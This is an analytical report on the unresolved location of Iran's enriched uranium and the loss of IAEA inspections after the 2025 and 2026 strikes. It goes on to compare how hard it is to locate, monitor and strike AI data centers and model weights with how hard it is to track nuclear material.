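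| Uranium for one bomb | 1 year | US officials, while Iran kept to the deal |
| Uranium for one bomb | Probably under 1 week | DIA, May 2025 |
| A crude device | About 6 months | Stricker |
| A nuclear weapon | Up to 1 year | US officials, before the 2015 deal |

"One year" appears twice in the table with different meanings. Before the deal, it was the time to make a whole weapon. Under the deal, it was the time to make the uranium alone, so a weapon would have taken longer. By these estimates, the deal made the uranium step at least four times as long, but anyone who compared the two figures without checking the definitions would conclude that it had changed nothing.

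The estimates also don't show whether Iran would try to build a bomb. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* points out that breakout measures technical capacity, not intent, and that people often discuss it without agreeing on what it includes. The figures seem to cover only the time after a decision to build a bomb. In June 2025, Iran could have been a week from a bomb's worth of uranium without building a bomb.

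For a government deciding when to strike, the order of the steps matters as much as the total time they take. Iran could have worked on the explosives and other parts first, in small workshops that are hard to find, and left enrichment until late. The Institute for Science and International Security argued that Iran might not start enriching until the fourth month of a six-month effort. Other countries that noticed nothing before then would have about two months to react.

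Inspectors might have had trouble giving even that much warning. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within one month, according to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). That target was sensible when enriching enough uranium for a bomb took a year, but by May 2025 Iran could probably have done it in a week. More frequent visits would help, but only at plants the inspectors knew about.

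### The plant that nobody inspected

On 12 June 2025, the day of the board's vote, Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The IAEA asked for immediate access and Iran agreed. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that day and the IAEA cancelled.

No inspector has been there since. In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA wrote that it still did not know the plant's exact location, its status, or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats told Reuters they believed the plant was in the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored enriched uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* also placed it there, but a senior diplomat said its location remained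 unknown.

To make access easier, the IAEA offered in February 2026 to begin by reviewing the plant's design in an office in Tehran. Iran had still not handed over the plans by November, according to i24NEWS's *IAEA raises alarm over lack of access to Iran’s Isfahan enrichment plant* (2026). Iran said the plant had been "subjected to" military attack, but inspectors cannot check this without knowing where the plant is.

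The plant could have been an empty hall, since Iran had said only that it was setting it up, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* (2026). Iran may also have announced the plant early as a protest against the vote. But inspectors had not been inside the centrifuge workshops for more than four years, so they could not say how many spare centrifuges Iran had or rule out that some were already in the hall.

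If the plant is in the tunnels, inspectors already knew something about the complex that houses it. Four declared facilities there stored uranium, and the IAEA had a right to inspect them. But inspectors could know what was in one tunnel without knowing what Iran was building in another. They had faced the same problem at Tuwaitha in the 1980s.

The plant also surprised at least one Israeli expert. Avner Vilan, who held senior positions in Israel's defense establishment, wrote in November 2026 that he had remembered only two enrichment sites, Natanz and Fordow, and had taken the Isfahan tunnels for a storage site (Israel National News, *Where did another enrichment site in Iran come from?*, 2026). He complained that Israel, the United States and the press had spoken only of strikes on tunnels or tunnel entrances and had never mentioned an enrichment plant. He calls Isfahan the third enrichment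 site, while the IAEA calls it the fourth plant because Natanz has two.

The agencies may have found the plant long before Iran declared it and kept quiet to protect a source, so one former official's surprise does not prove that they missed it. Vilan himself assumed that the Americans had a reason for bombing the tunnels. But if the agencies did not know, they had missed a new enrichment plant at one of the most closely watched nuclear sites in the world, and it was the kind of plant they had been warning about since 2007.

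A visit by the inspectors on 13 June would probably have established where the plant was and whether it had any centrifuges, which would have helped Israel and the United States too. Iran might have delayed the visit, and Israel would have risked losing surprise by waiting for it. But once the bombing started, Iran refused to let inspectors into any of the damaged sites, and the two governments had to depend on their own intelligence. Vilan doubted that they could follow everything at Isfahan from the air, because it is a sprawling industrial complex with many buildings and entrances.

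## Why is the location of Iran's enriched uranium still uncertain?

According to the IAEA, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing. The agency's inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms, but no inspector has checked the uranium since. A year later the agency could give no information on how much was left or where it was, and in November 2026 it was still asking Iran to account for the uranium, as Reuters reported.

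### Ten weapons' worth

The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched uranium, as enough for a first bomb. About 42 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent contains that much. Iran's 440.9 kilograms is a little over ten times that amount, which is why news reports say Iran had enough for ten weapons if it enriched the uranium further.

This yardstick gives only a rough estimate of how many bombs the uranium could make. The 25 kilograms allow for losses when workers turn the uranium into metal and shape it, but not for the uranium-235 that centrifuges would leave behind while enriching it to 90 percent. A skilled designer might also need less than 25 kilograms. Having the material is also different from building a weapon, and the IAEA has said that it has no credible indication of a coordinated weapons program (Crellin, 2026, *Much of Iran's near-bomb-grade uranium likely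 to be in Isfahan*).

Iran also had about 6,024 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 5 percent, containing up to 301 kilograms of uranium-235, compared with 265 in the 60 percent stock. The smaller 60 percent stock worries governments more because Iran has already done most of the enrichment work on it and could hide it much more easily. Iran had sped up production in the last months before the war. According to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, Iran announced in November 2024 that it would quadruple its monthly output of 60 percent uranium in retaliation for a critical resolution by the IAEA's board.

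### A truckload of cylinders

Iran keeps this uranium as uranium hexafluoride, which centrifuges use as a gas but which is a dense solid at room temperature. The whole 60 percent stock would weigh about 650 kilograms in this form and take up about 130 liters, less than a bathtub. Operators divide it among small cylinders because that much highly enriched uranium in one mass could start a chain reaction. A standard American cylinder for such material is 5 inches across and holds about 25 kilograms of the compound. If Iran's are similar, 27 would hold the whole stock, and even with protective packaging they would fit on one or two trucks.

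A centrifuge hall is easier to target than cylinders of enriched uranium. American planners could study Fordow for more than 15 years because the plant stayed in one place. It needed electricity, ventilation and a steady supply of equipment, which left traces outside the mountain. Centrifuges are also delicate, so an attacker may be able to wreck them without destroying the hall. Cylinders need no electricity, give off almost no heat, and could be stored in any ordinary building. An attacker has to know where they are on the day of the strike to hit them.

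Even a well-placed bomb might not get rid of the uranium. It could burst some cylinders and scatter their contents, or collapse a tunnel and bury the cylinders intact for someone to dig out later.

### The evidence for Isfahan

The best evidence comes from the last inspection before the war. According to Crellin, IAEA head Grossi said in March 2026 that the Isfahan tunnels had held "a bit more than 200 kg" of the 60 percent uranium at the time of that inspection. That is almost enough for five weapons. He believed Natanz still held some too, and said some of the uranium stored outside Isfahan might have been destroyed.

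Grossi also said the stock was "mainly" at Isfahan, which seems odd, since 200 kilograms is slightly less than half of 440.9. He may have been referring only to the uranium that survived, or more may have reached the tunnels after the inspectors' last count.

A satellite image from 9 June 2025, four days before the war, supports the second explanation. It shows a truck carrying 18 blue containers at the Isfahan tunnel complex. The roughly 240 kilograms of 60 percent enriched uranium not included in Grossi's figure would fill about 15 cylinders of the American type. If each blue container held one full cylinder, the truck could have brought in all of that uranium in a single trip.

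But the image cannot show what was in the containers. They may have held uranium enriched to a lower level, centrifuge parts, or nothing. If they held uranium enriched to 60 percent, it might already be part of Grossi's 200 kilograms, depending on whether the inspectors last counted before or after 9 June.

Iran's own statements are consistent with a transfer. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran told the agency as the bombing began that "special measures" were already in place to protect its uranium and machinery, and promised to explain them later. Moving the uranium into a deep tunnel, or to a place inspectors had never heard of, would be an obvious measure of this kind.

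### What the lack of visible removals can show

Even if the uranium was in the tunnels in June 2025, it may have been moved since. Grossi said in March 2026 that neither the IAEA nor others watching the site had seen movement indicating a transfer. He called it a "widespread assumption" that the uranium was still there, which fairly describes the strength of the evidence.

The lack of visible removals is stronger evidence that the uranium has not moved if observers were likely to see a removal. Analysts would very likely notice workers clearing a collapsed entrance, which takes heavy machinery and probably days. They could more easily miss a truck leaving an open entrance. If workers needed two hours to load the cylinders and a satellite photographed the entrance at one random moment each day, it would have about one chance in twelve of photographing the loading. The United States and Israel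 surely watch Isfahan more closely than that, but they have not said how closely.

In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that commercial images showed vehicles regularly coming and going around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels. The agency had also seen activity at Natanz and Fordow. Without access, it could not confirm the purpose of the activity at any of these sites. The vehicles at Isfahan might have belonged to crews repairing or reinforcing the entrance. Grossi evidently did not think they were removing the uranium, since he made his remarks a month later.

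Analysts disagree about how badly the bombing damaged the tunnels. In late 2025, the Institute for Science and International Security described the complex as heavily damaged, but Crellin wrote that it was the only target that appeared to have escaped serious damage. Both could be right if the bombs wrecked the entrances but not the chambers behind them. The uranium would then be hard to reach but in good condition.

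The institute also thought Iran might have stored enriched uranium in a 2007 tunnel complex near Natanz. It urged close scrutiny of continuing work there and at Pickaxe Mountain, a newer complex nearby where it thought Iran could rebuild its centrifuge program. Both sites are reasonable places to watch, but the fact that a tunnel could hold uranium cylinders is weak evidence that it does.

### What governments said

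Within days of the American strikes on 22 June 2025, governments were giving conflicting accounts of the uranium:

- Press reports of an early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) said that Iran had moved much of the uranium before the strikes.
- President Trump wrote on 26 June that nothing had left Fordow, because moving it would have taken too long and been too dangerous. Defense Secretary Hegseth said that day that he had seen no intelligence of a move.
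- The Financial Times reported, also on 26 June, that European governments had preliminary intelligence that the stock was largely intact and that Iran had not concentrated it at Fordow.
- In July a senior Israeli official told reporters that some of the uranium had survived and that Iran might be able to reach the part at Isfahan, though with great difficulty.

Some of these statements conflict less than they seem to. Trump was talking about Fordow, where satellite images from 19 June showed a line of cargo trucks. He said the vehicles belonged to workers pouring concrete over the shafts, which matches General Caine's account of the concrete caps. If Iran had already taken uranium to Isfahan on 9 June, Trump could be right that nobody removed any from Fordow at the last minute, and the DIA could be right that Iran had moved much of it before the strikes.

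None of these governments published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Europeans and the Israelis had separate sources or were repeating each other. Outsiders can conclude only that, by July, nobody with access to secret intelligence was claiming that the strikes had destroyed the whole stock. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* also judged that the uranium enriched to 60 percent had probably survived.

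### How inspectors lost track

Before the war, once inspectors had weighed a cylinder and checked its enrichment, they could put a numbered seal on it or point a camera at it. If the seal was still intact at the next visit, they could rely on the earlier measurement instead of repeating it. This is called continuity of knowledge, and it requires a record with no gaps.

The IAEA could no longer track the uranium once the bombing began and inspections stopped. By the end of June 2025 it had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law that suspended cooperation with the agency. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on steps for resuming inspections, including at the bombed sites. Iran cancelled that agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution against the country.

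Iran let inspectors return to undamaged facilities, and by late February 2026 they had visited 12 of the 13. The exception was a power plant in the early stages of construction. The inspectors had not visited any of the seven damaged facilities that had contained nuclear material, and Iran had not given them the report it owed on that material.

To rebuild the record, inspectors would have to find the cylinders, check their numbers and seals, weigh them, measure the contents, and compare the results with a declaration from Iran. Satellite images cannot replace this work because they do not show whether a cylinder is full or empty, or whether uranium is enriched to 60 percent or 5 percent. New images also cannot show what happened on days when nobody was looking.

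That might still leave a gap. A bomb would take about 42 kilograms of the 440.9-kilogram stock, or about 9 percent, so inspectors would have to find roughly 91 percent to rule out that enough was missing for one. Even with South Africa's full cooperation, the IAEA was left with an uncertainty of about 5 percent. Iran's stock has also been through two wars. If some cylinders burst under the rubble at Natanz, inspectors may never be able to measure what was in them. Iran could then say that the bombing had destroyed the missing uranium, and inspectors might not be able to tell whether that was true or Iran had hidden it. Analysts misread similar gaps in Iraq's chemical weapons accounts before 2003.

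Iran says it cannot allow normal inspections while it is under threat. In February 2026 it told the IAEA that such inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" and inconsistent with its security. Grossi replied that a country cannot make its safeguards obligations depend on the removal of perceived threats. He is right under the IAEA's reading of the law. But Iran's fear is understandable, because the list of cylinder locations that an inspector needs would be just as useful to someone planning another strike.

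### Months, years, or one to two years

While the uranium's location was in doubt, US officials were arguing in public about how far the strikes had set Iran back.

| Date (2025) | Source | Estimate | Stated confidence | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June (leak) | DIA | A delay of months | Low | First look at damage to the three sites |
| 25 June | CIA director | Years to rebuild several key facilities | No rating, but "credible intelligence" | Time to replace buildings and equipment |
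| 2 July | Pentagon spokesman | One to two years, probably nearer two | None | Delay to the program as a whole |

The DIA made its estimate within about two days of the strikes, before anyone could have inspected the underground halls, so its low confidence rating was appropriate. Hegseth used that rating to dismiss the estimate, but limited evidence does not make the opposite conclusion more likely.

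John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, said a day later that the agency had new intelligence from a historically reliable source, and that Iran would have to rebuild several key facilities "over the course of years". The source may well have been good, but this was a public statement by a political appointee, who did not explain what the source had seen. His claim was also narrower than the DIA's, because Iran could need years to rebuild Fordow and still resume some enrichment elsewhere within months.

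The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, gave the most specific figure on 2 July, ten days after the strikes, and attributed it to assessments within the department. By then analysts had had more time but still had no access to the sites. The disagreement continued in mid-July, when NBC News reported a further US assessment that the strikes had mostly destroyed only one of the three sites and that Iran could resume enrichment at the other two within months if it wanted to.

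All three estimates in the table depend on what happened to the uranium, but none gives its location. Before the war, the DIA estimated that Iran could probably enrich enough uranium for one bomb in less than a week. If Iran recovered the 60 percent stock and had a tenth of its old enrichment capacity, at a surviving plant or a hidden one, the same step would take up to ten weeks. Making the weapon would then take months more. If the stock was gone or out of reach, Iran would have to repeat most of the enrichment, and an estimate of one to two years would be more plausible.

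So the estimates based on damage to buildings were probably too reassuring about the uranium, even if they were right about the buildings. Iranian officials have said that the damage at Natanz and Fordow has stopped the country's enrichment. That is credible, since all three plants known to have been working were destroyed or badly damaged, but inspectors have not been able to verify it. They also don't know whether Iran has undeclared spare centrifuges, which would make a smaller, secret plant possible, or what is in the uninspected plant that Iran announced at Isfahan.

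### What the 2026 war changed

When the United States and Israel resumed their attacks on 28 February 2026, inspections stopped even at the undamaged sites.

In June the IAEA reported new damage, based on commercial images and Iran's letters. It described damage to the entrance buildings of the larger enrichment plant at Natanz and to a structure about 350 meters from the reactor at the Bushehr power plant. It also reported severe damage to a plant at Khondab that makes heavy water, which some reactors need. The agency listed no new damage to the Isfahan tunnels.

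The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* (2026) pointed out that the agency's assessment had hardly changed after three months of a war meant to keep Iran from getting a bomb. This doesn't mean the attacks achieved nothing, because the IAEA had no access to the damaged sites before or after the war. It would probably have written much the same report whether the bombs had missed the uranium or buried it.

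The war did end some checks that inspectors had still been able to make. In February the IAEA could confirm that, as of late December 2025, nobody was separating plutonium at two facilities in Tehran. By June it could no longer confirm this for either. Since the new war began, inspectors have visited only Bushehr, on 1 to 3 June and again on 12 to 15 September. Bushehr's working reactor uses Russian fuel enriched to about 4.5 percent, so inspectors learned nothing there about the 60 percent stock.

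Intelligence about Iran's intentions also went out of date. The US judgment before the 2025 strikes rested on Khamenei not having authorized a bomb. He was dead by early July 2026, and that judgment is little help in predicting what his successors would do with the uranium if they could reach it.

### No inspection, removal or agreement

For a few weeks in the summer of 2026, it looked as though inspectors might learn where the uranium was. *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) reports that on 14 June Pakistan's prime minister announced that the United States and Iran had reached a memorandum of understanding to end the war and begin nuclear talks. Under the memorandum, as Fortune (2026) described it, Iran would at a minimum dilute its enriched uranium on site, under IAEA supervision.

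Diluting the uranium, or "downblending" it, means mixing it with uranium that contains less uranium-235. Bringing 440.9 kilograms down from 60 to 5 percent with natural uranium would produce about 6 tonnes, which is much harder to hide and needs far more work to turn into bomb material. Iran could reverse the process by enriching the uranium again, as Stricker pointed out to Fortune, but that would take much longer than starting from 60 percent. Inspectors supervising the dilution would also have learned how much uranium Iran still had, or at least how much it was willing to bring out.

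On 24 June Grossi said that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but Iran said that they would do so only after a final deal, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). In early July Trump ended both the memorandum and the ceasefire, according to Annahar's *Why U.S.-Iran talks collapsed* (2026). The 60-day negotiating period ended in August without an agreement, and Trump turned to economic pressure, according to Davenport's *Trump Threatens Economic Warfare on Iran* (2026).

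The IAEA's next two reports recorded no progress. On 1 September, according to Murphy, the agency wrote that it had lost continuity of knowledge more than a year earlier. On 13 November it repeated that its lack of information about the uranium was a serious proliferation concern. Iran had told the agency that month that talks about inspections could not go ahead while Trump was threatening Iranian nuclear facilities. AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) adds that the agency suggested "technical and gradual measures" and said it could return at short notice.

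Sending the uranium abroad would also have settled where it was. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reported that Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, ruled that out again on 11 November. The United States, Britain, France and Germany were still demanding access on 19 November, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026). Inspectors did not find the reactor fuel that Syria had hidden until 2026, and they found it only because a new government invited them in.

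The United States has offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear program. Iran complained about the offer to the IAEA and stressed that the agency must keep its information confidential. Someone who helped load the cylinders could be far more useful than another satellite image, as defectors from Iraq's program were in 1991. But a reward that large will also attract people who make things up, and in Iraq, inspectors on the ground could check what the defectors said.

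## How does an AI data center compare with a nuclear site as an intelligence target?

Inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium partly because a truck or two could carry all of it. The most valuable product of an AI data center, a trained model, is even easier to move because it is a file. Foreign governments can usually find a large data center, because it uses as much electricity as a city and satellites can see it being built. They will have far more trouble learning what its chips have produced.

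### Finding the buildings

Nearly all the electricity a computer chip uses turns into heat, which the operator must remove. Researchers often measure AI computing in "H100-equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia chip. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that a cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 150 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts a cluster of 10,000 at about 10 megawatts. The table compares these figures with those for the nuclear plants in earlier sections.

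| Facility | Approximate power use or heat |
|---|---|
| Centrifuge plant making ten bombs' worth of uranium a year | 0.3 to 1.6 MW |
| Data center with 10,000 H100s | 10 MW |
| Syria's al-Kibar reactor, if it had run | 25 MW |
| Data center with 100,000 H100s | 150 MW |
| Reactor making ten bombs' worth of plutonium a year | 250 MW |
| Largest known AI data center, computing equipment only | 1,037 MW |

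By this measure, a large data center resembles a reactor much more than a centrifuge plant. It is also easier to recognize before it starts operating, because workers install the cooling equipment outdoors. Syria ran the cooling pipes for its al-Kibar reactor underground to the Euphrates.

The research group Epoch AI has shown how much outsiders can learn about data centers without secret sources. According to the group's *Methodology*, its researchers start with news reports, company announcements and existing databases, then search commercial satellite images for cooling units on or around a building, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. A warehouse or factory may have one of these features but seldom has all of them. Local permits can list the number of generators and the owner's name, and sometimes include blueprints.

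Researchers estimate a data center's size by counting its cooling units and their fans, calculating how much heat the units can remove, and inferring how much power the computers use. At one Google data center, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, which implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow listed in a permit for the site implied almost exactly the same capacity.

The method is usually less exact than that. Specifications for cooling equipment suggest that an estimate could be off by a factor of two. Where the researchers had another figure for comparison, the model's results were 77 to 118 percent of it, but they had partly tuned the model on the same data. They expect 80 percent of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. At one Microsoft site, they mistook condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which they recognized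 as unrealistic for the building's size. Even so, a factor of 1.4 is small compared with Osirak, where estimates of annual plutonium output differed by a factor of eight or more.

Epoch AI's survey began with 13 large American sites, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch's *AI data centers*. It now covers 96 sites, and on 3 December Epoch estimated its coverage at 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide because nobody knows exactly how much AI computing exists.

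Epoch has few staff and looks mainly at big sites that opened in 2024 or later, so the world's AI computing outside its 46 percent is not necessarily hidden. But the figure is a poor guide to how well the method would work against a government that wanted secrecy, because most of the sites are in the United States, where companies announce their projects and local authorities publish permits. Epoch has estimated the capacity of a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia from afar, so the method can work in China, though Huawei may not have been trying to hide the site.

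Any list of important AI data centers goes out of date quickly. The largest ones go from empty land to operation in under two years, and the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, today's record holder will have about a tenth of the computing power of the record holder in two years. Companies already buy data center tracking from the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose model uses satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

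### What the chips are doing

An agency that has found a data center and estimated its size still does not know whether the chips are training a new model, answering customers' questions or testing a research idea. Epoch notes that companies may use the same data center for all of these. An operator can also switch the chips from one job to another without changing anything a satellite could photograph.

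Some of the buildings may not be used for AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. Infrared images can help show that a data center is running, because its temperature stays nearly constant all day, but the temperature is steady whatever the chips are computing. Electricity records have a similar weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also draw steady power around the clock, and that US officials have identified 137 large cryptocurrency sites in the United States.

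Nuclear inspectors can test a plant's dust for traces of enrichment, but a data center contains no substance equivalent to fissile material. A chip used to train a dangerous model last month and to translate emails today carries no trace of the earlier job. The best evidence would be the operator's own records. An article in War on the Rocks suggests that an agreement could require data centers to produce logs of their use, and that future hardware could authenticate the logs cryptographically. Both measures would need the owner's cooperation, which a government considering a strike probably would not have.

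It can also be hard to tell whose computing a building contains. Epoch often cannot find out who uses a site, or how much of it, because the rental deals are secret. Shah and Feldman (2026) describe American and Chinese companies leasing space in the same building. Veld and Baker, in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, examined 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48 percent of them, weighted by investment. An attack on a data center could therefore destroy a foreign company's property. It could also cut off computing for hospitals or banks that rent it there, much as the Al-Shifa strike cut off medicines.

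On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck three Amazon data centers in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. Iranian state media claimed that Iran targeted the one in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Amazon rents computing to many kinds of customers, so even if the claim was true, it described only part of what the facility did.

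### What outsiders know about unreleased models

A data center's size indicates how much computing power an AI project has, but the results also depend on the researchers' methods and data, which satellites can't see. The models a company sells are some guide to its abilities, but they may be well behind its best work.

Mills (2026), in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely, and some want to keep future ones for internal use. If the companies did that, outsiders would lose their main evidence of what the models can do.

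There is public evidence that the gap is real, although the sources were anonymous and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. An agency that judged Anthropic only by the models on sale would have underestimated it.

According to Mills, recent advances also shocked the companies' own researchers. This unpredictability is a worse problem for forecasting than secrecy. Iranian engineers could calculate how long their centrifuges would need to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, and foreign analysts who knew the number of centrifuges could do the same. An AI developer often can't predict what a model will be able to do before training and testing it, so even a spy with access to every internal plan might be wrong about when a capability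 will arrive.

Nobody has agreed on how much computing makes a model dangerous. The IAEA, by contrast, has set figures for how much plutonium or uranium a first bomb takes, and experts who dispute those figures mostly argue for somewhat smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten compared proposals for international AI agreements, four of which would ban training runs above a fixed number of arithmetic operations. The limits in those four range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, a factor of 1,000.

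That range makes it nearly impossible to give an AI equivalent of Iran's "breakout" time. An H100 chip has a peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, 100,000 H100s would reach the lowest of the four limits in about three and a half hours and the highest in nearly five months. Better training methods also reduce the computing needed for a given ability, so a limit that is right today may be too high in a few years.

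Intent is no easier to establish for an AI data center than for a nuclear site. In Iran, the decision to build a bomb rested with one man, Khamenei, and US agencies said in March 2025 that he had not authorized one. A company that trains a general-purpose model may not have decided what to use it for, and its employees may disagree about whether to use it at all. A government could also take over a civilian model later without building anything new.

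Outsiders do have one advantage with AI data centers, because people in AI companies talk. The best informants on Iraq's nuclear program came forward only after the 1991 war, whereas Mills's sources spoke while the two companies were still building the models. But these were American companies dealing with an American reporter, and a secret government project would presumably be stricter about leaks.

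### Computing that nobody has declared

An agency that knows about a rival's biggest data centers still has to find out what else exists. In the most direct recent research on this question, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most data centers of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is trying to conceal them. Smaller data centers are harder to tell from ordinary buildings. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and at 100 the facility fits in a 12-meter container.

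Koopmanschap and Barten base their threshold largely on a single test, in which AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. The program identified every data center in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this limit and add that intelligence agencies may do better than public research.

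Even a detection program that found every large data center could mislead users searching a whole country. If it wrongly flagged one ordinary building in every thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce 1,000 false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts in the entire world, so most of the alarms in any one country would probably be false.

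Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can rule out the existence of a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government is actively hiding it, though they consider a site near the top of that range difficult to conceal. A hidden site with 100,000 would be significant but would have only about 9 percent of the computing power of the largest known site.

Investigators can also count chips instead of buildings. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and their memory, so outsiders can estimate total production fairly well. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace all but about a million, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The real maximum is probably far lower, because a million chips in one place would draw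 more than a gigawatt and be very conspicuous.

Smuggling adds to the uncertainty about how much AI computing China has. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. If the highest figure is right, most of China's AI computing at that time was smuggled. By contrast, before the June 2025 war, the IAEA could report Iran's enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram.

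Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could hide the training of a leading model in data centers on the seabed. They found that the state could manage power and cooling but not repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Teague and colleagues therefore think a state would be more likely to choose an underground site or a disguised building on land.

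A large secret site also needs technicians for these repairs, and any of them might talk, as might the site's suppliers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes using suppliers' records to find hidden data centers, since these need many specialized parts besides chips. American planners could have learned what Iraq's Al Furat plant was for from the German contract for it.

The same study suggests borrowing an IAEA practice called design information verification, in which inspectors compare a building with its plans. In a data center, this could reveal a hidden room full of chips, the equivalent of Iraq's secret enrichment machines at Tuwaitha.

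According to Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, developers cannot hide the biggest data centers but could spread a training run over many small ones, with growing losses in efficiency. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that this would make projects harder to detect and shut down. A government considering a strike would then face many inconspicuous targets instead of a single obvious one.

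Renting raises a different problem because a customer can divide a job among several cloud companies, so that each sees only part of it. Seferis and Fist argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that the companies could probably detect this from what they can already observe about their customers' work. Such detection would help a government with legal power over the companies. The United States has that power over the many data centers abroad that its companies operate, but a rival's domestic providers would be unlikely to share their records with it.

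### Copying a model

A strike on a data center could do serious and lasting damage to the hardware. Epoch estimates that a site costs about $38 billion for each gigawatt of computing equipment, $26 billion of it for servers and networks. Replacements depend on a few suppliers. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest chip patterns, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all the most advanced processors. A country that could not buy from them might be unable to replace what it lost, like Iraq, which tried to buy another reactor after 1981 and failed.

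The model weights might survive without a scratch. They are the product of investments worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, but a developer can copy them like any other file. Consider an imaginary model whose weights take up 2 terabytes:

1. Two terabytes is 2 trillion bytes, or 16 trillion bits.
2. A 10-gigabit link carries 10 billion bits a second.
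3. Dividing the first by the second gives 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

At full speed, a 100-gigabit link could copy a complete AI model in under three minutes, leaving it in two places. A real transfer would take somewhat longer, since links seldom run at full speed. Someone could also put the whole model on a portable drive.

Iran's uranium can be in only one place at a time, so inspectors who found nearly all of it would know that too little was missing for a bomb. An AI model, however, can be copied. If investigators found nine of ten copies, the tenth would still work as well as the original, and they could not infer from the nine that it existed.

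Suppose a government knew that exactly five copies of a model existed and had a 90 percent chance of locating each one correctly. If the errors were independent, it would have a 59 percent chance of locating all five correctly. With 20 copies, the chance would fall to 12 percent. A company that serves customers from many data centers needs copies in all of them. It may keep fewer copies of an unreleased model, partly for fear of theft, but outsiders cannot check the number.

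A copy is useful only to someone with chips to run it, so destroying hardware would still matter. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them could hold the hypothetical 2-terabyte model, and a few more would provide the extra memory needed to run it. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites are useful only for much larger facilities. A developer with so few chips could not serve millions of customers or train a much better model, but it could still run the one it had finished.

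An attack during a training run might not erase much either. Developers save the unfinished weights at intervals in case hardware fails. If they keep copies at another site, they would lose only the work done since the last copy, although they would still need new chips to continue.

Israel had a visible deadline at Osirak, the reactor's start-up. The equivalent moment in an AI project is when the developer finishes a model and copies it. The chips then start another job, and the building looks the same.

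### Blueprints and bombs

Critics of the nuclear comparison often say that computing is too widespread to control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses one such critic, Mueller, who argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would therefore require unrealistic control over computers in general. It also warns that if distributed training keeps improving, outsiders could lose the ability to detect large training runs within a decade.

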